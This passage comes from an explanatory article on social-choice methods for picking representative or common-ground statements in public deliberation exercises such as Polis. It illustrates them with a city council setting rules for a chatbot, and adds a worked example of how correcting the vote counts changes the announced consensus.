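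A package vote requires recruiting people again, and approval may hide strong opposition to one rule. The council should publish the votes on individual rules alongside the package result and tell voters what will happen if they reject the package. People may accept a mediocre set of rules if the alternative is having none.

### Sharing the list among different opinions

Instead of a single consensus list, the council could also choose a set of statements that represents the range of opinion. Suppose there are ten statements, and 60 residents accept only the five cautious ones while the other 40 accept only the five permissive ones. If the council picks the five statements with the most overall agreement, all five will be cautious. Ranking them by agreement in both groups doesn't help either, because no statement has support in both.

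Halpern and colleagues treat this as an election in which the statements are candidates for a committee. They use a modest standard of fairness called justified representation. For a list of five, it requires that if at least a fifth of the participants all accept some statement, at least one of them accepts a statement on the list. The five cautious statements fail this standard because none of the 40 permissive residents accepts any of them.

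One rule that meets the standard is proportional approval voting. Each participant contributes 1 point for the first statement on the list that they accept, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the best list has the most points. The possible lists in this example score as follows:

| Cautious statements | Permissive statements | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 137 |
| 4 | 1 | 165 |
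| 3 | 2 | 170 |
| 2 | 3 | 163 |

The rule gives three places to the 60 cautious residents and two to the 40 permissive ones. It doesn't need to identify the groups first, because another statement adds little for a person who already has several on the list.

On real data, the difference from a simple popularity list varies. Halpern and colleagues tested 13 Polis data sets at three list lengths, predicting the missing votes. Ranking by overall approval failed their test of representation, which is stricter than necessary, in 38% of these cases. The contrast was greater in votes from two opposing political forums on Reddit. About a quarter of those voters approved of at most one of the ten most popular comments, compared with fewer than a tenth for a list chosen by a method based on proportional approval voting.

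*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tried to combine bridging with representation. The researchers used comments about campus protests from two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, they picked the eight comments with the highest agreement in whichever group (left, centre or right) supported the comment least. On average, 15% of participants approved of none of the eight. When the researchers also required justified representation, this fell to 4%, while the total bridging score fell by only about 6%.

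The loss in bridging score was small because one or two well-chosen comments met the requirement, leaving the other places for the best bridging comments. Revel and colleagues prove that a list of eight could lose seven-eighths of its bridging score in the worst case, but this is unlikely when opinions fall into a few groups. However, each participant had voted on only a few comments, and Remesh's software predicted their other votes, so some of the people counted as represented may not have liked the comments chosen to represent them.

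Requiring representation doesn't remove platitudes either. A single statement that everybody accepts satisfies justified representation, because every group then includes somebody who accepts something on the list. Halpern and colleagues therefore removed the most popular statements before their tests. The council could do the same and publish two lists, one of the shared statements and one that represents what people think about everything else.

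A list can also aim to leave out as few people as possible. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* studies a method that repeatedly adds the statement accepted by the most people who don't yet accept any statement on the list. If everyone has voted on every statement, the method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% as many people as the best possible list would. A variant can respect quotas, so the council could require at least one statement on privacy. But this approach doesn't give out places in proportion to how common each opinion is, so a list of five might give one place to an opinion held by 200 residents and one to an opinion held by ten.

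### Five positions on abortion

Short statements chosen separately may still give a poor idea of what any one person thinks. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model write complete positions. They asked 100 US residents for their opinions on abortion policy and wanted five statements, each representing a fifth of the participants. The model tried to write a statement that suited some fifth of the participants as well as possible. The software then set those people aside, and the model wrote the next statement for the rest.

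Fish and colleagues then recruited another 100 people and matched 20 of them to each of the five statements. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their opinion "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below the midpoint of the scale. Fish and colleagues used one full statement to represent each person partly because using several partial statements would tend to produce vague and inoffensive ones.

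The 84% measures how well the list describes people, not how much they agree. Everyone can feel perfectly represented by five statements that contradict one another. This makes the 84% easy to misreport as agreement, but it also makes the list more informative. Each statement represents an equal share of people, so readers can see roughly how common each position is. However, the model has to predict what people would think of statements they haven't seen, and a minority of 5% may not get a statement.

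### Venkat's trial

In an MIT thesis, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) used a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample to test whether people notice the difference between three ways of summarising a discussion. The first was Polis's own method, based on its opinion groups. The second used social choice theory to select comments that portray all perspectives. The third used a theory of argumentation to make sure that comments within a perspective don't contradict one another.

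*Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) explains how the last approach can work. The method starts with a map of which arguments conflict, looks for the largest sets of arguments that are consistent and include answers to objections, and then picks a few of these sets to represent the voters. This would address the Dutch association's complaint that Polis's statements were unconnected, but somebody has to work out which arguments conflict.

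Participants in Venkat's trial rated how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's. Because the trial was randomised, differences between the people who saw each summary are unlikely to explain the result. The trial is the most direct evidence that a different selection rule can improve on the current one.

But a summary might make people feel represented by including their own opinion, while giving them no idea how many others share it. To test for apparent consensus, researchers could show the same summaries to people who hadn't taken part and ask them to guess how participants voted on the contested statements. The better summary would lead to smaller errors. Venkat also thinks the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real exercises.

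### A veto in proportion to size

A representative set of statements does not help when the council needs one rule. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) ask when a single statement counts as common ground. To protect every possible group of participants, including groups that no software has identified, they propose giving each group veto power that grows with its size.

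Suppose residents rank ten drafts of a rule on medical questions. A group can block a draft if its members all prefer enough of the other drafts to it. A group with 40% of the residents must prefer more than 60% of the drafts, so if its members rank the drafts alike, they can block the three they like least. A group with 15% can block only its last choice. The drafts that no group can block form the proportional veto core, which always contains at least one draft.

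A majority vote would choose a draft that 60% of people put first and the other 40% put last, but the veto rules it out. Chooi and colleagues criticise the voting rule in Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine because it can let a slight majority override everyone else.

The result still depends on which drafts are in the pool. If seven of the ten drafts are cautious and three are permissive, a cautious minority of 40% can block all three permissive drafts. The permissive majority can block only five of the seven cautious ones, so a cautious draft wins. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the source of the drafts. In their tests, which used preferences that ChatGPT simulated for imaginary people, common voting rules sometimes chose statements that a large group could block. Statements that a language model wrote as common ground usually did well, but did considerably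 worse when the model wasn't suited to the population. The veto also requires people to compare drafts, which takes more effort than pressing "agree".

### Rules for a chatbot when people disagree

When people can't agree on how a chatbot should behave, its developer can keep the dispute in the rules instead of dropping the subject.

A conditional rule works if people disagree about a general principle but agree about many of the cases. The council might propose that the chatbot repeat the dose printed on a packet of ordinary painkillers, but refer anyone who mentions a child, a pregnancy or another medicine to a pharmacist. If both groups accept this, the vote on "decline medical questions" had hidden some agreement. If they don't, the council at least knows which cases they disagree about. However, every condition needs its own vote, and the chatbot may not recognise when a condition applies.

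If no condition settles the disagreement, the developer can keep the distribution of opinion. In the council's original exercise, about 58% of residents wanted the chatbot to decline medical questions, but the two groups' answers differed widely. The developer could train a model to predict how each group would judge a response, instead of training only on the majority's answer. The developer could then tell when a response had majority support but strong opposition from one group. Keeping participants' conflicting criteria, as OpenAI's researchers did in the full version of their data set, makes this possible.

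A distribution doesn't determine what the chatbot should do, though. The chatbot could decline 58% of the time, but then two residents with the same question could get different treatment by chance, which neither group asked for. Distributions are more useful for questions about opinion, where the chatbot can describe the disagreement, or for matters such as tone, where each user can choose a setting. A set of full positions could serve the same purpose. In *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a sequel to the abortion study, Fish and colleagues also produced five statements that represent US opinion on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. A developer could offer some of these as settings.

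The rules can list the remaining disputes as open questions. An entry might record that residents were divided over whether the chatbot should give doses of medicine, that it will decline to do so for now, that the supplier made this decision, and that the council will review it in six months. The chatbot might behave the same way if the rules left the subject out, but with the entry residents would know who had decided and whom to ask for a change. The developer would lose the ability to present the whole document as the public's choice, but very little else.

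### One set of votes, seven headlines

Suppose 400 residents of another city vote on 200 statements about its chatbot, and each casts 40 votes. A statement gets about 80 votes on average, and Polis finds two groups, of 240 and 160 people. The city announces the ten top-ranked statements as rules that residents agree on. It then goes back to the votes and tries some of the corrections in turn, counting a statement as accepted if at least 80% of both groups agree and as rejected if at least 80% of both disagree. With invented results, the headline might change like this:

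| Step | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Use the automatic report | Ten top-ranked statements | Residents agree on ten rules |
| Count all the statements | 58 accepted, 14 rejected, 38 divisive, 90 in between | Residents share an opinion on 72 of 200 statements and split on 38 |
| Merge duplicates | 31 ideas accepted, 9 rejected, 12 divisive, 48 in between | Residents share an opinion on 40 of 100 ideas and split on 12 |
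| Test the top ten ideas on held-out votes | 94% average agreement in the half that chose them, 90% in the other half | Ten ideas have about 90% support |
| Weight the held-out votes | Average agreement falls to 88% | Ten ideas have about 88% support |
| Recompute the groups | Two of the ten lose their majority in one group | Eight ideas have majority support in every group |
| Remove what officials had already planned | Three of the eight remain | Residents support three changes the city had not planned |

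Some corrections increase measured agreement and others reduce it. Counting every statement adds 48 that both groups accept and 14 that both reject, none of which appeared in the first announcement. Merging duplicates then lowers the total, because several popular statements meant the same thing.

The fall from 94% to 90% is due to luck, and it is small because each statement had a reasonable number of votes. Weighting matters most for statements that one group of residents was more likely to see. One of the ten statements received 40 votes from the second half of participants. Of these, 30 votes came from the 100 people who arrived in the first week, and 27 of those votes were to agree. The other ten came from the 100 people who arrived later, and seven were to agree. The raw agreement rate is 34 out of 40, or 85%. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers it to 80%.

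The regrouping uses everyone's votes again, because half the votes would be too few for small groups. When the software forms four groups, one contains 60 people who had been split between the original two. Only five of the 12 members who voted on one of the top ten ideas accepted it, and four of 12 accepted another. Both ideas involve keeping records of residents' chats. If 85% of this group really accepted an idea, five or fewer of 12 voters would accept it less than once in a thousand tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation even after several regroupings.

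The officials' review makes the largest difference to what the city has learned. Five of the eight remaining ideas, such as having the chatbot give correct opening hours, were already in the city's plans. The three new ones are to delete chats after 30 days (86% agreement), keep the telephone helpline (84%) and publish the chatbot's mistakes every month (82%).

The city still doesn't know how many people accept all three ideas. From the figures for each idea, it can tell only that the share is between 52% and 82%. Since each resident voted on a fifth of the statements, only about three people are likely to have voted on all three ideas, so the existing votes can't narrow the range. To find out, the city would have to hold a new vote on the package.

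Until then, a fair announcement would say that residents in both groups support three new changes and reject nine other ideas, such as passing questions to advertisers. It would also list the 12 other ideas on which they are split. This would be less exciting than the first headline but much more useful to a city official.

### Opinions that never reached the table

If nobody wrote a statement about the police using chat records, regrouping, reweighting or dividing the votes won't show the city what residents think about it. At best, the city can estimate how much is missing, with a method that ecologists use for undiscovered species. The method starts by counting the ideas that came up only once. If 60 of the 200 statements express an idea that appears nowhere else, there is roughly a 30% chance that the next statement would contain a new one. The estimate is rough, because participants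 may avoid repeating what they have already seen, and it doesn't identify the missing ideas. To find those, the city has to interview people or look at sources outside the exercise.

People who never took part leave a larger gap. In Bowling Green's 2018 exercise, about 3% of the population participated. If 90% of participants agreed with a statement and nothing were known about the other residents' views, support in the whole town could be anywhere from 2.7% to 99.7%. Both extremes are implausible, but any narrower estimate depends on assuming that the absent residents resemble the participants.

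Weighting by age or neighbourhood makes it a little safer to assume that the people who voted resemble those who didn't. If only ten renters voted, each can count for more, but they may still differ from the renters who ignored the invitation. A random sample is better. According to Open Rights Group's *Data and Democracy*, a report on political campaigning, the British think tank Demos was the first organisation to run Polis with a nationally representative sample. Recruiting such a sample costs more than sharing a link, and even a careful one leaves out people who refuse to take surveys.

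The people missing from a vote on a city chatbot's rules may include those who can't read the languages offered, those without internet access and those who want nothing to do with chatbots. Some of them will depend on any services the city closes once the chatbot is running, but they are among the least likely to follow a link and vote.
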